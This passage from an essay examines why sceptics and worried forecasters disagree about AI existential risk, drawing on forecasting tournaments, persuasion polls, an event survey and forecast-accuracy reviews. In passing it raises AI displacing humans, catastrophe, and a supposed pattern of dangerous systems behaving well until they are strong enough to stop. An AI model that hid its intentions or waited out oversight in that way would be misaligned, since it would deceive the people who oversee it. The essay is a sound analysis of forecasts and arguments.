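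The groups agreed on more than their risk estimates for 2100 suggest. Sceptics put the chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work by 2100 at 90 per cent, and worried participants put it at 88 per cent. Sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. But the sceptics' median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045.

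Besides timing, the sceptics and the worried group disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to danger. These disagreements reflected broader assumptions. Sceptics started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, 80,000 Hours' account of an interview with Ezra Karger, one of the project's leaders, adds that sceptics consider the world more resilient. A list of replies can include an answer to "the world usually changes slowly", but the sceptic bases that belief on everything she knows about history, and no single reply can remove much of that support.

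One reader of the Institute's summary thought the result counted heavily against the believers. The reader wrote that if a long argument cannot move clever people with a good record of prediction even to 1 or 2 per cent, it is nowhere near good enough to overcome the general unreliability of long arguments about the future. But the sceptics said they doubted the value of many-step theoretical arguments for forecasting in general. If they would have resisted a sound argument of this kind almost as firmly as an unsound one, their resistance is weak evidence against this one. Such resistance may still be wise, and the record of long arguments about the future gives some reason to think it is.

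Koçak, Puranam and Truong reached a similar account of the dispute in *Why They Disagree* (2026, first posted in December 2025), without bringing anyone together. They used several language models to break down guests' statements about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and premises. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, looking for *root* disagreements, which would remain even if the two sides settled all their other differences.

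| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Guests mentioned current facts most often, but disagreed about them much less than that frequency would suggest. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Correcting a sceptic's facts about existing systems will often not address such disagreements.

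About three-quarters of the conclusions in the whole study, which also covered jobs and relationships, depended on at least one unstated premise that the models had to infer. This is another reason to think lists of stated objections are incomplete. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. However, Koçak and colleagues note that the reasoning people expressed, which is what they analysed, may differ from the private reasoning behind an opinion.

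### Short arguments and counterarguments

Most people will never spend 80 hours on AI risk, so their responses to a paragraph or an evening talk also matter. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes four quick polls of about 570 Americans in total. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to extinction or a substantial loss of human power, read one short argument, rated it, and then estimated the chance again.

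In its first poll, AI Impacts showed counterarguments under each argument. Afterwards 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. If people had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 80 polls. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments for the main poll of 500 people. About 100 people (20 per cent) raised their estimates and about 75 (15 per cent) lowered them, a split at least as uneven as chance alone would produce about once in 15 polls. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 per cent.

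The counterarguments therefore seem to have outweighed the arguments, though this compares separate polls, and the first was very small. No version included replies to the counterarguments. A reader of the results suggested adding replies and wondered whether they would reverse the effect again or just cancel out the counterarguments.

The experiments on reinstatement, such as the one about Alex's car, suggest that replies would mostly cancel out the effect of counterarguments. An experimenter who measured only the effect of the replies could mistake a return to the first estimate for a rise in worry. A useful version of the poll would therefore randomly assign people to read the argument alone, the argument with counterarguments, or the argument with counterarguments and replies, and compare their final estimates.

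The poll also showed how noisy such estimates are. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. People rated it the third most compelling, though it was also the third worst at raising estimates. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate from 26 per cent to zero. People also gave much lower first estimates when they chose from buttons showing ranges, perhaps because buttons for "less than 1 per cent" and "1 to 5 per cent" made low answers seem more acceptable.

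The least effective argument was that many experts take the risk seriously. One reader pointed out that the argument used 5 per cent as an example of the experts' credence, while the median participant had started at 11 per cent. People who take experts' estimates as a guide have good reason to lower their own when they learn that experts give a lower figure, so a believer who cites such a figure may make them less worried.

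Short readings hardly changed experts' views. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field had AI experts rate nine statements, including common objections such as "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading a randomly assigned text. Three texts were warnings, one each by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article on AI that did not mention existential risk. Experts became slightly more concerned overall, but the data were too weak to show that the readings had caused the change, and readers of different texts gave similar answers.

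Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so the study would probably have missed a modest effect. It also measured agreement with objections, not credence in catastrophe, so even a clear fall in support for the off switch objection would not have shown whether those experts had become more worried.

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with research on AI safety. Among experts who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising systems more capable than people, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of those who did not. But people who are already worried have more reason to learn such terms, and safety researchers have to know them. Familiarity with another term, "instrumental convergence", had a correlation of only −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks,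 so it accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that view. The superforecasters of 2023 learned the arguments thoroughly and remained sceptical, which suggests that unfamiliarity is not the whole explanation.

### An evening of objections and answers

An event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 came closer to answering objections one by one. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and others. One was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions.

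Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, reported on the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after the event. The respondents' average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies continue largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 per cent to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them.

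| How much people had heard about the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Someone who has heard an argument before should respond less to hearing it again, because her estimate already accounts for it. The smaller changes among well-informed people fit this explanation. The fall among experts comes from only two people, so it may be due to chance.

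However, before the event, people who had already heard a lot about the arguments gave about the same estimates as newcomers. If the arguments had a large and lasting effect, the first group should have arrived more worried. The effect may wear off, or newcomers who choose to spend an evening hearing arguments that AI will kill everyone may be unusually worried to begin with. The audience was not typical. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5 per cent.

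The survey had no control group, so some of the rise may have come from answering the same question twice, or from the influence of a persuasive speaker and a sympathetic crowd. About half of the 180 attendees are missing from the comparison. Respondents chose from seven probability ranges, so a small change of mind could register as a 20-point shift or not at all. Kestin and Soares did not survey people between the talk and the questions, so the effect of the original case can't be separated from the effect of the answers to objections. Repeating the survey a few months later would show how much of the change lasted.

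### Objections overtaken by events

Some objections predict that AI will be unable to do something, or unable to do it for decades. Events can refute these predictions, and that kind of refutation is much less likely to be mistaken than one based on argument.

Several such predictions have failed. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared predictions with results on the Olympiad and three other tests of AI. Superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

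Forecasters made the same mistake more recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed forecasts covering the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better, and heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. In March 2025 Todd had projected AI's abilities at the end of 2026 by extending existing trends, and those projections were also too low.

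At least one group of forecasters came close. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. The median was also fairly close on most of the other tests, though it was 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills. Forecasts for one year ahead may be more accurate than longer-range ones because slow and fast growth differ less over a year.

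AI systems have also become good at forecasting. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on the Institute's own test. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He suspected that they were the wrong tool because they did not seem able to produce insights near the limits of human knowledge. He withdrew this view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), after AI systems solved important open problems in mathematics and took 5 of the top 10 places in a forecasting competition.

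How much a failed prediction should change someone's credence in catastrophe depends on what was predicted. A sceptic who said that AI could not yet do something may have been right at the time, as de Neufville thinks he probably was. If AI later does it, that shows only that progress was fast enough to overtake the claim. But if the sceptic said that this kind of AI could never do it, AI's success also removes a reason to expect the method to hit a limit in the future. In Field's survey, only 27 per cent of experts agreed that existing methods could produce AI better than the best human scientists. Those who disagreed because they thought such methods could never solve an open problem in mathematics no longer have that reason.

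The Institute found no clear sign that people who were wrong about the Olympiad are probably wrong about catastrophe too. On the 38 tournament questions resolved by then, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, though superforecasters were somewhat closer. In 2024, for example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Expecting slow change would have made forecasts more accurate on that question but less accurate on the ones about AI.

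### Whether sceptics became more worried

If sceptics' estimates were low because they believed AI was decades away, those estimates should have risen as AI improved. The best way to find out is to ask the same people repeatedly, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the panel's answers from summer 2025 with those from April and May 2026. Panel members forecast AI's impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9.

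Experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. The panel was not designed to persuade its members, and fast progress is a likely reason that both the experts and the more sceptical superforecasters raised their forecasts. Superforecasters' median date for AI that matches very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work is now 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050.

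People can expect AI to have a larger impact without expecting it to be more dangerous. Seventy per cent of the superforecasters expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58 per cent of the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a later survey of the panel that did cover catastrophe, but it gives no earlier estimates from the same people. It is therefore unknown whether sceptics' estimates of catastrophe have risen as AI has progressed.

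That survey does indicate how much they might reasonably rise. It defined a catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Suppose someone accepts both figures and, for simplicity, ignores intermediate rates of progress. If recent events raise her credence in rapid progress from 20 to 50 per cent, her credence in catastrophe should rise from 3.6 to 6 per cent. Even if she becomes certain of rapid progress, her credence in catastrophe should rise only to 10 per cent.

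Other sceptics have reason to move much less. The sceptics of 2023 already gave a 90 per cent chance to AI outperforming people at most mental work by 2100. If catastrophe requires AI of that kind, becoming certain that it will arrive would raise an estimate of 0.12 per cent to only about 0.13 per cent. These sceptics could reasonably remain unalarmed by news of AI's abilities, because their low estimates depended mostly on what they expected to happen once such AI existed.

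Their expectation that AI would not displace humans as the main force in the world until about 2450 is a different matter. Someone who gives a 30 per cent chance to a very bad outcome over a thousand years, and then decides that AI will displace humans around 2050 instead, should probably move much of that 30 per cent into this century. She may still think that people would survive most of the bad outcomes. But if she brings the date forward by 400 years without changing her estimate for 2100, she should be able to explain why.

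A sceptic may answer that she has other objections, such as that governments will act after the first serious accidents. Some members of the Institute's panel gave this reason for doubting that AI would kill a tenth of humanity. The median superforecaster still saw a 70 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Sceptics had this kind of reason before AI improved further, since their expectation that society would respond well was already one of the main differences between the two sides in 2023.

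New objections can be reasonable too, because better AI provides new evidence about safety as well as ability. Suppose an advance in AI's abilities doubles the odds a sceptic gives to catastrophe, and a year of wide use without serious harm then halves them. She is right to return to her original odds, provided that a year of serious harm would have raised them. A believer may think harmless use shows much less, since he expects dangerous systems to behave well until they are strong enough to stop behaving well. He should then say what behaviour in today's systems would reassure him.

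It is hard to tell afterwards whether someone found a new objection in the evidence or went looking for one to protect her old estimate. The 2023 project offers a way to check, because participants recorded in advance what their estimates would be if various things happened by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a fairly informative question for a sceptic whose estimate is 1 per cent. She thinks an event is 20 per cent likely, and would move to 3.4 per cent if it happened and 0.4 per cent if it did not. If the event happens and she is still at 1 per cent, either she has since learned something reassuring or she was wrong about what would change her mind. Worried participants made the same kind of forecast, so in 2030 researchers can check whether they lowered their estimates when they said they would.
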